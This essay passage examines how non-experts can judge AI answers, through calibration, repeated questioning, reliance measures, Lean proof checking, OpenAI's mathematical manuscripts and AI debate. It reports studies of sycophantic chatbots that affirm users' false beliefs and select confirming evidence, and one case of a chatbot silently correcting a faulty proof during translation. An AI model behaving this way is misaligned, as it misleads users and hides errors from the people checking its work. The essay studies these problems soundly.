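A user would need to know less about the system's limits if each answer came with a good estimate of how likely it was to be right. A system is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Calibration is necessary but not sufficient. In the example above, a system that attached 94% confidence to every answer would be perfectly calibrated, but its user could not tell which questions were hard. A more useful system would give 98% confidence to the easy ones and 60% to the hard ones.

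*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) compared three signals from GPT-4.1-mini on 50 graduate-level science questions: its stated confidence, the probability it gave to its answer being true, and how often it repeated the answer when asked many times. All three correlated only weakly with correctness (0.19 to 0.31), and on average they differed from the model's actual accuracy by 30 to 39 percentage points. The test was small, and the model is much less capable than those of late 2026.

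It can even be unclear whether a signal suggests that an answer is right or wrong. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, studied Qwen3-8B, a small open model that can answer with or without writing out its reasoning first. A higher internal probability for an answer meant that it was more likely to be right when the model answered without reasoning, but more likely to be wrong when it reasoned first.

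Even when an AI's confidence scores are calibrated, people may not use them well. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) gave doctors 30 short cases to diagnose. The doctors made a diagnosis, saw a simulated AI's diagnosis with a confidence score that was calibrated by design, made a final decision, learned the right answer and then rated their trust in the AI. When a doctor's first diagnosis differed from the AI's and the AI was wrong, the doctor switched to its diagnosis 26% of the time if trust was high and 8% of the time if it was lower. When the AI was right, doctors rejected its diagnosis 68% of the time if trust was low and 40% of the time otherwise.

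The doctors' general opinion of the AI seems to have affected how they treated individual answers, even though each answer came with an accurate estimate of its reliability. But Srinivasan and Thomason didn't assign trust at random, so doctors who were less sure of themselves may have both trusted the AI more and switched answers more often. Inappropriate reliance fell by up to 38% when the AI gave arguments for its answer at times of low trust and against it at times of high trust.

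### Asking the same system again

Ben might test an answer by asking the system the same question again. Suppose the system answers 90% of questions like his correctly, always repeats a correct answer, and repeats a wrong one 80% of the time. Out of 1,000 questions, it repeats 900 correct answers and 80 wrong ones. A repeated answer is therefore right 900/980 of the time, or about 92%, so getting the same answer again raises Ben's confidence by only about two percentage points.

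An independent source would help much more. If it is also right 90% of the time and the questions have yes/no answers, the two sources agree on 810 right answers and 10 wrong ones out of 1,000, so an answer they share is right about 99% of the time. The second source's agreement has a likelihood ratio of 9 (0.9/0.1), compared with 1.25 (1/0.8) for the repeated answer.

The 80% in this example is roughly realistic. Althoubi gave eight models the same 1,171 problems, eight times each, and measured how often two of a model's wrong answers to the same problem were identical. If a model gives six wrong answers to a problem, four of them B and two of them C, then 14 of the 30 ordered pairs match, which is 47%. On multiple-choice questions, the Qwen3 models' wrong answers matched 74% to 77% of the time when they reasoned first, and 59% to 65% of the time when they did not. The figures were lower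 on open-ended mathematics. The chance that a wrong answer recurs is a little lower than these match rates, because the second answer might be right.

Reasoning therefore made these models' errors more consistent, though also rarer. Ding found a similar problem with GPT-4.1, using data from 53 people on a graduate computer science course who put each question to the model 50 times. On 77% of the hard science questions, at least 80% of the model's answers were the same, and 48% of those majority answers were wrong. Nobody recorded the exact model version, but a smaller run on a known version produced much the same pattern.

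Repeating a question still gives some evidence of whether the answer is right. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) calls agreement a graded but noisy signal. A randomly chosen right answer has higher agreement than a randomly chosen wrong one between 61% and 85% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In the example, a changed answer also proves that the system was wrong the first time, but this reveals only 20 of the 100 errors.

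Asking a system the same question many times and taking the most common answer can be less accurate than asking once. If a system gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, the majority of three replies is right only 35% of the time. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that this happened to small models on most of a set of hard science problems, and that users could not identify when to avoid the method from either of two signals that take little compute.

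A different AI system isn't fully independent of the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they choose the same wrong answer more often than they would by chance, especially if they come from the same developer or are both very accurate. Suppose the second source in the example is another model, and it is wrong on half, rather than a tenth, of the questions the first gets wrong. The two then agree on 850 right answers and 50 wrong ones, so a shared answer is right 94% of the time.

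### Systems that agree with the user

The value of a sycophantic system's agreement depends on how often it also agrees with mistakes. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites a finding by Wang and colleagues (2025) that models from seven families agreed with a user's stated incorrect belief 64% of the time on average. Suppose such a system also agrees with 95% of correct beliefs. If Ben starts out 50% sure of something and the system agrees, he should be only 95/159, or about 60%, sure. If he treats its agreement like a neutral answer from a source that is right 90% of the time, he will be 90% sure.

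Batista and Griffiths are interested in a less obvious problem, which arises even if everything the system says is true. Suppose someone has some evidence d₀ and states a hypothesis h*, and the system replies with an example d₁ that it has chosen to fit h*. The person takes the example to be a fair sample of the world and updates by Bayes' rule. Averaged over the hypotheses people might state and the examples they might get,

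average of P(h, given d₀ and d₁) = P(h, given d₀)

for every hypothesis h. If 80 out of 100 people start out with a wrong hypothesis and 20 with the right one, the group gets no closer to the truth, but each person grows surer of the hypothesis they stated. With fair samples, they would gradually move towards the right one.

To test this, Batista and Griffiths had 557 people try to discover a rule for sets of three numbers. Everyone first saw 2-4-6. In each of three rounds, they guessed the rule, said how confident they were, and got another example from a chatbot running GPT-5.1. The rule was that all three numbers had to be even, but a natural first guess is that the numbers go up by two. A chatbot could reinforce this guess by offering 8-10-12, which also fits the real rule.

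| How the chatbot chose examples | People who found the rule | Change in confidence (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| From a random list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People did about as badly with the chatbot that had no instructions as with the one instructed to confirm their guesses. Those given random examples found the rule five times as often, and those who didn't find it had reason to doubt their guess. More people dropped out of the random group before giving a final confidence rating, which may have affected the comparison, and the puzzle was abstract with little at stake. It is unclear whether the chatbot's examples came from a tendency to please users or from interpreting the task as illustrating their guess, but the effect on the user's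 evidence is the same either way.

Knowing about sycophancy gives users only partial protection. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulated 100-round conversations with users who updated their beliefs perfectly. In each round, the user stated an opinion on a yes/no question and the chatbot replied with one piece of evidence, which a trusting user would take to favour one side by a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Twelve more replies for one side than for the other are enough to take such a user from 50% to over 99% sure of that side. Users almost never became 99% sure of the false answer when the chatbot was impartial, but half of the trusting users did when it always supported the opinion they had just stated.

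Chandra and colleagues then simulated users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and estimated how often it was. Far fewer of these users became sure of something false, but still more than with an impartial chatbot when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic. Above 50%, the users noticed and stopped believing the chatbot. Restricting it to true statements didn't solve the problem, because it could still choose which truths to mention, and well-informed users found this selection harder to detect than made-up claims.

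In these simulations, a sycophantic reply depends on the opinion the user has just stated, though real conversations are messier. Ben can make such replies less likely by asking a neutral question in a new conversation, which is easier than working out afterwards how much to trust the system's agreement.

### Relying too much and relying at the wrong times

Researchers often say that people rely on AI appropriately if they accept its advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Nobody can do this without already knowing the answer. Someone who accepts advice that is 98% likely to be right has been unlucky rather than foolish if it turns out to be wrong. Mikhaylova and colleagues criticise another common standard, that if a system is right 80% of the time, people should follow its advice about 80% of the time. People could meet this standard and still follow the advice in the wrong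 cases.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, offer a better definition. They assume that a person forms an answer before seeing the AI's. The person's reliance level is how often they end up with the AI's answer when the two differ:

reliance level = P(the person chooses the AI's answer, given that it differs from their own)

The appropriate level of reliance is how often an ideally rational person would follow the advice if they had the same information about each case and wanted the best expected result. But two people who follow advice equally often can get very different results, depending on which advice they follow.

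Suppose a user and a system disagree on 100 yes/no questions. The system is right on 72 of the 80 ordinary questions but only 4 of the 20 unusual ones, where the user has relevant information that it lacks. A user who can recognise the unusual questions does best by following the system only on the other 80, a reliance level of 80%.

| User | Reliance level | Right answers | Lost by relying too much | Lost by following the wrong advice |
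|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises the unusual questions | 80% | 88 | 0 | 0 |
| Always follows the system | 100% | 76 | 12 | 0 |
| Follows it on 80 questions at random | 80% | 66 | 0 | 22 |

The last user has exactly the right reliance level and the worst score. Guo and colleagues measure the two kinds of loss using the best result that anyone could get at the person's reliance level. Discrimination loss is how far the person's own result falls short of that best result, and reliance loss is how far that best result falls short of what an ideally rational person would get at the appropriate level. They then divide both losses by the most that a rational person could gain from looking at each case instead of always following the better of the two sources.

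Guo and colleagues applied this to an earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law school admission questions with an AI's help. Bansal and colleagues had suggested that explanations didn't help because they made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that people did rely on it too much, but that nearly all the loss in performance came from misjudging which advice to accept. Their main estimate exaggerates the loss because it compares people with an ideal person who knows more about each case than anyone could, but a more cautious estimate supported the same conclusion.

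The people in that experiment therefore needed to know when to trust the AI less, and telling them to trust it less in general would have done little for them. In another experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that they would nearly always have done best to follow it.

Ben has no answer of his own worth comparing with the system's, so the definition doesn't fit him exactly. But he also has to choose between accepting its answer and doing something else, such as calling the clinic, and he can make both kinds of mistake. He might call about everything or nothing, or call about the wrong things.

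### Does judging the system take competence too?

Ben was supposed to need knowledge of the system's limits because he lacks competence in probability. If he needs that competence to learn the limits, he is no better off. If he takes someone's word for them, he needs to know how reliable that person is, and so on.

*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann 2026) gives the example of a doctor who asks an AI model about a puzzling case. The model has scored 95% on a test of medical diagnosis, but she wants to know how well it does on cases like this one. Which cases are like this one depends on what is causing the illness, which is what she asked the model to find out. One of Lange's grounds for withholding deference, that a question lies outside the domain in which people have tested the system, raises the same difficulty.

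Queloz and Beckmann conclude that one has to examine the mechanisms inside the model to see whether sound ones produced the answer. Researchers may be able to do that, but neither the doctor nor Ben can, so they would have to trust the researchers. The objection is right that nobody can judge a system without some competence or some trust.

Ben may still be able to judge the system, because that can take much less competence than answering the questions himself. He could find ten screening problems with published solutions, put them to the system and compare its answers with the published ones. A system that was right only 60% of the time would have less than a 1% chance of getting all ten right. One that was right 90% of the time would have a 35% chance, so his test can expose a bad system but can't distinguish a good one from an excellent one. The test would also overstate the system's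 accuracy if the system had learned from those problems.

Trust in a tester can also be better founded than trust in the system. Schmidt and Blatt think most users should rely on certifiers, institutions that test systems against recognised standards and that other experts and the public can criticise. Certifiers would need to know the main choices that went into a system's design, and they should test how people use it as well as how it performs alone. This moves the trust rather than removing it, but to a source whose mistakes many people have the means and the motive to expose. (Outside experts and formal proof can also check a single answer.)

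The doctor's problem is harder, because no certifier can test a system on a case that nobody recognises as a known type. She can still see that the case is unusual, which is a good reason to lower her confidence well below 95%, even if she can't say by how much.

### What Ben can realistically know

Ben can learn some of the system's limits without probability theory. He won't learn that it is right 98% of the time on one kind of question and 60% on another, but he can learn roughly which kinds of question people have tested it on, whether those tests used his version, and whether they asked for a choice between options or for a full answer like the one he got. He can also learn that a confident tone, a repeated answer and agreement with something he has just said are all weak evidence that an answer is right, and that a changed answer is a warning.

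Calculating the chance of illness from three given figures is a standard exercise, and Ben could reasonably be confident in the system's answer if he had seen good results on such exercises. But those results would be little evidence that the system can judge whether the figures apply to him. If he can't tell whether he doubts the calculation or the figures' relevance to him, he should ask himself, before skipping a follow-up examination, whether he would still skip it if the system were right only 60% of the time.

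## Checks that can replace one's own competence

Ben may know roughly how often the system gets problems like his right, but he can't tell from that whether this answer is one of its mistakes. Ana can check the answer herself, but Ben would have to rely on a check by someone or something else, and it would help him only if he could understand the result.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. He lists five kinds of evidence: the arguments the experts give, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by third parties, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

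A novice usually can't tell whether an expert's argument is good, but Goldman thinks the novice can learn something from how experts argue. An expert who answers every objection is probably better informed than one who keeps ignoring them. But he warns that a quick, smooth performance may only reflect style. This problem is worse with AI systems, which can argue smoothly and persuasively for almost anything.

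Goldman gives the example of a guru whose slavish followers believe whatever he says. A thousand of them add nothing to his word, because they would agree with him whether or not he was right, which gives their agreement a likelihood ratio of 1.

Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that agreement can count for something even when it isn't independent. That seems right for followers who chose their guru carefully, since their choice is some evidence that he knows his subject. But AI systems don't choose one another this way. They agree partly because they learned from much of the same text by similar methods, so they can pick up the same mistakes.

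Asking more systems doesn't solve this problem. If they all learned the same false answers to 50 of 1,000 questions, even a hundred systems would agree on those 50. Human experts share textbooks too, but they also see different patients, and some advance their careers by showing that a textbook is wrong.

Third parties appraise human experts by awarding degrees and licences. An exam result is a weaker credential for an AI system than for a doctor, because the doctor has also spent years treating patients under supervision. Experts can instead appraise a particular answer, but it matters who chose them. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* reports that a group of mathematicians advised AI companies not to pick individuals to see results early. The group thought the selection could be biased and companies could benefit from the reputations of the people they picked.

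When Ben asks an AI system for a probability, its developer's interests hardly matter, because the company gains little from one figure rather than another. Those interests matter a lot when he asks whether chatbots are good for children. Asking a rival company's system wouldn't help much there, because both companies want people to use chatbots.

A novice can check some of an expert's past claims because, as Goldman points out, claims that are hard to judge when they are made can become easy to check later. Few people can judge a prediction that there will be an eclipse on a certain day, but on that day anyone can look up and see whether it happens. AI systems are especially easy to test in this way, because testers can ask them thousands of questions with known answers. Ben's own case will add little to the record, however. Even if he turns out to be ill, the 9% estimate may have been right,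 since about one in eleven people with his result are ill.

### How a computer checks a proof

Goldman's evidence mostly helps Ben to judge the source. In mathematics, a computer can check the argument itself. Programs called proof assistants do this, and Lean is one of the best known. Suppose someone wants to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even:

1. They write the claim in Lean's language, which requires an exact definition of every term. A number a is even if there is a whole number m such that a = m + m.
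2. A person or an AI system writes a proof. If a = m + m and b = n + n, then a + b = (m + n) + (m + n), so m + n is the number that the definition requires.
3. Lean expands this into a proof term, a complete record of every step, including small ones that the author left out.
4. A small program called the kernel checks that every step obeys fixed rules of logic and that the whole record proves exactly the claim from step 1.

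If the author had offered m + n + 1 instead of m + n, the kernel would have rejected the proof, however persuasive the explanation. This is why a user doesn't need to follow the proof. A bad argument might convince Ben 80% of the time, but only a faulty kernel would accept a bad proof.

*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) explains that people who accept a Lean proof by an AI model have to trust only the checker, not the model's reasoning. The checker, called the kernel, is small so that people can audit it. AI-written proofs sometimes rely on unproved assumptions, but Lean can list every axiom a proof uses.

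The user also has to trust that the formal statement means what everyone thinks it means. Suppose the author in the example had mistakenly defined a number a as even if there is a whole number m such that a = m. Every whole number would then count as even, and the kernel would still accept a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even, although the proof would show only that the sum of two whole numbers is a whole number. Similarly, in the screening test example, Lean could confirm that 0.009/0.0981 is about 9.2%, but not that Ana belongs to a group in which 1% of people are ill.

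Such mistakes are common. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes 50 statements that people formalised by hand and reviewed. AI audits later found mistakes in 11. In a larger collection of 3,604 formal statements, contributors had corrected such mistakes 511 times by October 2026.

Comparing a statement with its intended meaning takes much less reading than checking the proof. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) examines ten proofs that OpenAI released in August 2026. The statements made up 0.263% of the Lean text, or about 57 kilobytes of 21.6 megabytes. But they used 218 custom definitions, and a reader would have to compare each one with the standard meaning. According to OpenAI's records, no human expert in the field had done so.

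Checking that a formal statement matches the original is easier if someone translates it back into ordinary mathematics and compares the two, as human auditors do on *Prove2Me* (2026), a platform for formal proofs. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) warns that the translation back may be unfaithful too. It also treats a changed statement as worse than a failed proof, because readers will take a proof of the changed statement as an answer to the question they asked.

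### When the proof and the paper differ

Even if the formal statement is right, a Lean check doesn't show that the accompanying written proof is sound. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a simple example. They asked a chatbot to translate into Lean a faulty proof that

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1

The claim is true because the left side equals (x − 1)²(x + 1), which can't be negative when x is at least −1. The faulty proof gave (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead, which is −1 when x = 0. The chatbot corrected the mistake without mentioning it and produced a valid Lean proof, so the check succeeded although the written proof was wrong.

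Bastounis and colleagues found mismatches of this kind in OpenAI's proof, announced in September 2026, that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down. In one step, OpenAI's paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives, while the Lean version needs five. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does prove the result, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

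A non-specialist who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can therefore rely on the Lean check, provided the formal statement correctly expresses the theorem. But the check doesn't guarantee that the argument in the paper is sound, which matters to someone who wants to learn from that argument or reuse one of its steps.

### The four-colour theorem

Philosophers debated computer proofs long before AI systems wrote any. The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no neighbouring regions share a colour. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it by reducing the problem to nearly 2,000 cases, which took a computer over a thousand hours to work through, more than any mathematician could check by hand.

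Thomas Tymoczko argued in "The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance" (1979) that the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem changed the idea of a proof. Mathematicians can normally survey a proof, meaning they can read it from beginning to end and check it. Nobody could survey this one, so belief in the theorem rested partly on an experiment with a machine. Tymoczko imagined Martian mathematicians who so admire a genius called Simon that they accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. He thought an appeal to a computer has the same form, and that only empirical evidence of the computer's reliability could make it any better.

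Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied in 1980 that ordinary proofs also depend on experience, because anyone doing a long calculation has to trust their memory and notes. This seems right, and it makes the four-colour proof less unusual than Tymoczko thought.

In "Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds" (1998), Tyler Burge argued that someone who relies on a computer proof can have a priori knowledge, which is knowledge whose justification doesn't depend on experience. On his view, people are entitled to accept what a rational source appears to tell them unless they have reason to doubt it. They need their eyes to read the computer's output, but what they see isn't part of their justification.

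Burge's entitlement doesn't help Ben much with a chatbot, because the chatbot's known mistakes give him a reason to doubt it. Tymoczko would ask for evidence that the machine is reliable, and proof assistants have very good evidence of this kind. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version of the four-colour proof that a proof assistant could check. People could then rely on a small checker that had been used on many other proofs, instead of software written for that one theorem.

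### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, all produced by an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* states that the average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, and that many of the proofs have Lean versions. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results have one.

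A day later OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two used. OpenAI also revised fourteen others.

Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but also expects errors, possibly serious ones, in some of the proofs that have no Lean version. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He found seven of them relevant, and only one had a Lean check, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

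A proof can have a Lean version before anyone understands it. One of the manuscripts proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. A day after the release, Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that the proof had a Lean certificate but that apparently no human had yet understood it. By contrast, human experts have since worked through the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis about prime numbers, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

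A non-specialist can be almost certain that the formal statement of a Lean-checked result is true. To be equally sure of the result as OpenAI describes it, they also need someone competent to confirm that the description matches the formal statement. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five physicists made this kind of check for a later OpenAI result about Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. They confirmed that the Lean version matched the problem, although they did "not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof. Ben could also accept the result without fully understanding the proof, but he would be trusting the physicists about the match. Because OpenAI convened the committee, he might want to hear from other physicists too.

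The same division of labour should work even better when a claim is short and well known. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, presented a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had worked out with the AI model Claude. The proof runs to about 17 million lines of Lean, too many for anyone to read, but the hypothesis can be stated in one sentence. Dagens PS's *AI-beviset för Riemannhypotesen håller*, citing The Guardian, reports that two organisations that support Lean have full confidence in the proof.

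For a manuscript without a Lean version, a non-specialist has little evidence except the model's reliability and opinions like Sutherland's. They could reasonably think that one picked at random is probably right, perhaps after repairs, but they shouldn't base much else on it. If a result depends on three manuscripts that each have a 90% chance of being right, and their errors are independent, there is only a 73% chance that all three are right.

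Readers can't infer the model's error rate from the number of published results either. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems, and Sutherland thinks it should also publish the ones the model failed to solve. It would be especially useful to know how often the model wrongly claimed to have solved a problem. Failures it admitted would show the limits of its ability, but they would be no reason to distrust the proofs it does offer.

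### Hearing both sides

Most questions can't be settled by formal proof. Another possible check is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a less informed judge decides which is right. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. They hoped that a capable opponent looking for flaws would make a false claim harder to defend.

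Debate also improves on Goldman's evidence from how experts argue. A human expert may win because they are a better speaker, but experimenters can have the same model argue both sides. If one side then does better, the reason is more likely to be its position.

Early results on debate were encouraging under favourable conditions. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had judges answer questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Human judges got 60% right without help and 88% right after a debate, while weaker AI models improved from 48% to 76%. But the debaters could quote the story, and software marked which quotations were genuine, so the judges could trust those quotations without reading the story. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that when debaters had no information hidden from the judges, AI judges did not consistently do better with a debate than by answering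 directly.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on little-known scientific and technological developments. One question was whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or merely supported early research. Judges chose between two answers, read a debate and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, with three turns of up to 100 words each. Other judges questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for one of the answers whether or not that answer was right.

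| Judge and method | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Individual people, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Individual people, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, debate and weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

Debate helped people, unlike a single adviser, but individuals who heard a debate were still wrong 42% of the time. About half of the judges began with a false belief about the general topic, which helps explain the low starting figures. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that improvement, from 50.6% to 58.4%, could easily have been due to chance (p = 1.0).

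Among AI judges, the fall for Claude Sonnet 4 may also have been chance (p = 0.068), but adding more judges didn't significantly improve accuracy. When several copies of the same model discussed a case, a minority with the right answer gave in more often than a minority with the wrong answer did. The pattern reversed on panels of different models.

GPT-5.2 was right about 85% of the time before any debate, so a person with no knowledge of the topic would have done much better by adopting its answer than by judging a debate. Debate is most useful when no source with a known track record is available, or when people have reason to think that a capable system might mislead them.

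Debate may become less useful as AI systems improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites experiments from 2025 in which debate worked better than the other oversight methods tested, but all of them succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate on claims about Covid and climate change. Debate protected AI judges from confident wrong arguments better than a single adviser did, but the results could still depend on who spoke first and how strong the debating models were.

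Ben could hold a small debate. If one side argued for 90% and the other for 9%, the second could point out that the first had ignored how rare the illness is. Ben might see that this was a good objection even though he couldn't do the calculation. In the same debate, Ana would have to choose between two wrong answers, because her symptoms make the right figure about 53% and neither side would have any reason to argue for it.

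### Questions without a check

Suppose the illness runs in families. Ben asks the AI system whether he should tell his sister about his test result, even though she once said she would rather not know about such things.

None of the checks helps much with the moral part of this question. No later event will show who was right, the way an eclipse shows whether astronomers predicted it correctly. Thoughtful people disagree about such cases, and if several AI systems agree, that may only reflect how their developers trained them. Lean could confirm that Ben's duty to tell her follows from the premise that people must always share medical information with relatives, but people disagree about that premise. He could listen to a debate, but to find out that debate helps judges, experimenters had to compare the judges' answers with the right ones, and this question has no agreed answer.

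Contested historical judgements are partly like this. Ben can check whether a quotation from 1914 is genuine, or whether a historian held the view the AI attributes to her. But historians who have read the same documents still disagree about how much blame Germany bears for the First World War. Since Ben can't rank those historians, he can follow Hardwig's advice and suspend judgement.

He can't do that about his sister, because saying nothing is also a choice. But he can check parts of the question separately. A doctor can tell him how strongly the illness runs in families and whether early treatment would help her. If the doctor also tells him that a follow-up examination will soon settle whether he is ill at all, he could wait for the result.

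If Ben still has to decide, the system can list considerations he has missed and give the best case for each answer. Some philosophers think people should understand the reasons for their moral views rather than adopt those views on someone else's word. Even if they are wrong, Ben has little reason to treat the system as an authority here. Nobody has shown that it judges such questions better than he does, and he knows his sister. His first reaction may also be wrong, so it would help to talk to someone else who knows her. If he is still unsure and she would lose nothing by a delay, he should probably wait, since he can tell her later but can't take it back once he has.

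## Deliberate adoption and absorption by default

Published tests, a nurse's opinion or a proof checker can help Ben only if he thinks to consult them. If he reads the AI's reply and simply comes to believe the 9%, he may never do so. Many people probably use chatbots this way much of the time, and it isn't obvious that they are always wrong to.

### What makes adoption deliberate

A person deliberately adopts a conclusion from an AI system if:

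- they recognise that the conclusion comes from the system,
- they have a reason to rely on the system for this kind of question, and
- they would stop relying on it if they saw signs of error.

Ben would meet this standard if he thought, "The AI says 9%. It has done well in tests on problems like this, so I'll go with that unless the clinic tells me otherwise." He would absorb the answer by default if he read it and told a friend the next day that positive results on these tests don't mean much, as though he had always known it.

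Recognising the source lets Ben use what he later learns about it. If a newspaper reports that the system gives wrong figures for medical tests, he needs to know that his 9% figure came from that system in order to reconsider it. His reason for relying on the system also has to fit the question. The system may write excellent recipes, but that is no reason to trust it about screening.

It is harder to tell whether Ben would stop. He may sincerely believe he would and be wrong, and the best evidence is how he reacted the last time the system made a mistake. He also can't react to errors he can't detect, such as a wrong false-positive rate, though he could notice if the system contradicted itself or the nurse looked surprised.

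Deliberate adoption does not require a separate decision about each answer. A bookkeeper may use a calculator hundreds of times a day without wondering whether to trust it. She still adopts each total deliberately, because she knows it comes from the calculator, has good reason to think that calculators add correctly, and would check if five small bills came to £40,000. If she decided afresh each time, she would lose much of the time the calculator saves her and gain almost no accuracy.

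So following a considered policy can be as deliberate as deciding case by case, but a good policy is harder to find for a chatbot than for a calculator. A calculator only does arithmetic, so the bookkeeper's reason for trusting it covers everything she can ask it. Ben might start by asking the chatbot for a calculation and, four messages later, ask whether he can skip the follow-up examination. His reason for trusting it covered only the calculation, and he may not notice that he has gone beyond it. He could protect himself by setting a limit in advance, such as never cancelling an appointment without calling the clinic.

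### Three hard cases

Suppose two bookkeepers ask the same AI system every tax question that comes up. Mary started after comparing fifty of its answers with the tax office's published guidance. Tom started because it was quicker than looking things up. They now ask the same questions and believe the same answers, so their methods look equally reliable.

If the tax rules changed, Mary would have a reason to repeat her test because she knows roughly what it covered, but Tom has no test to repeat. Tom's habit can still become deliberate. If he has used the system for a year, would have heard from the tax office about any serious mistake, and would have stopped if he had, he can now rely on its track record. If he wouldn't have heard about mistakes, he could easily confuse a lack of complaints with a good record. Mary could also lapse into absorption if she forgot about her test and stopped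 paying attention. What keeps their reliance going matters more than what started it, as it did when Ana checked the argument late.

People can also be deliberate and badly wrong. Suppose Ben spends an evening on the developer's website, reads forty testimonials from happy patients, and concludes that the system is excellent on medical tests. He knows where the 9% came from, he has a reason to believe it, and he would stop believing it if he saw a mistake. But the testimonials are hardly evidence, because the company could have found forty happy patients even if the system were poor.

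Requiring a *good* reason would exclude Ben's case, but deliberate adoption would then include most of what it takes to know a system's limits, and it would be harder to say what he did wrong. He thought about whether to rely on the system and stayed alert to mistakes, but he had poor evidence. It seems clearer to say that he adopted the answer deliberately and that this didn't make his reliance rational.

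Finally, Ben may remember the 9% six months later but not where he got it. Most knowledge is like this. Few people remember, for example, who told them that Canberra is the capital of Australia. Malmgren's *Is There A Priori Knowledge by Testimony?* discusses Tyler Burge's idea of a "purely preservative" process, which keeps a belief available but "adds no force to a justification or entitlement". Burge thinks memory can work this way. If so, Ben is still entitled to the 9% if he had good grounds for it at the start, but forgetting the source can't make up for a lack of them.

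This seems right, but forgetting the source still leaves Ben worse off. If he later learns that the system is unreliable, he won't know to question this belief. He might also ask the same system again, get 9% again, and mistake the answer for independent confirmation, though repeating the question provides only weak evidence. He should note where his important beliefs came from.

### Trusting by default

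So far Ben has needed a reason to rely on the system. But people often believe each other without a reason to trust the speaker. In Graham's *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony* (2016), a stranger says that she grew up in Spokane and that the weather there is nothing like Seattle's. The listener has no evidence either way about whether she is trustworthy. May the listener believe her?

Reductionists, who follow David Hume, hold that a listener needs positive reasons to think that a speaker is sincere and competent, and should suspend judgement without them. Non-reductionists, who follow Thomas Reid, deny that such reasons are needed. In "Content Preservation" (1993), Burge defends his Acceptance Principle, under which people are entitled to accept what others present to them as true, as long as they can understand it and have no stronger reason not to. Graham (2018), in *Testimony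 and the Scope of the Apriori*, lists C. A. J. Coady, David Owens and Joseph Shieber among the principle's other defenders.

Burge calls this an entitlement rather than a justification because a person can have it without being able to cite any reasons. This is a strength of the view, since small children learn much from their parents long before they can give reasons for trusting them. Non-reductionists also object that reductionism is too individualistic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, they think people know as much as they do only because they belong to a community that shares knowledge. A reductionist can reply that adults have plenty of evidence about when people tell the truth, even if they rarely think about it.

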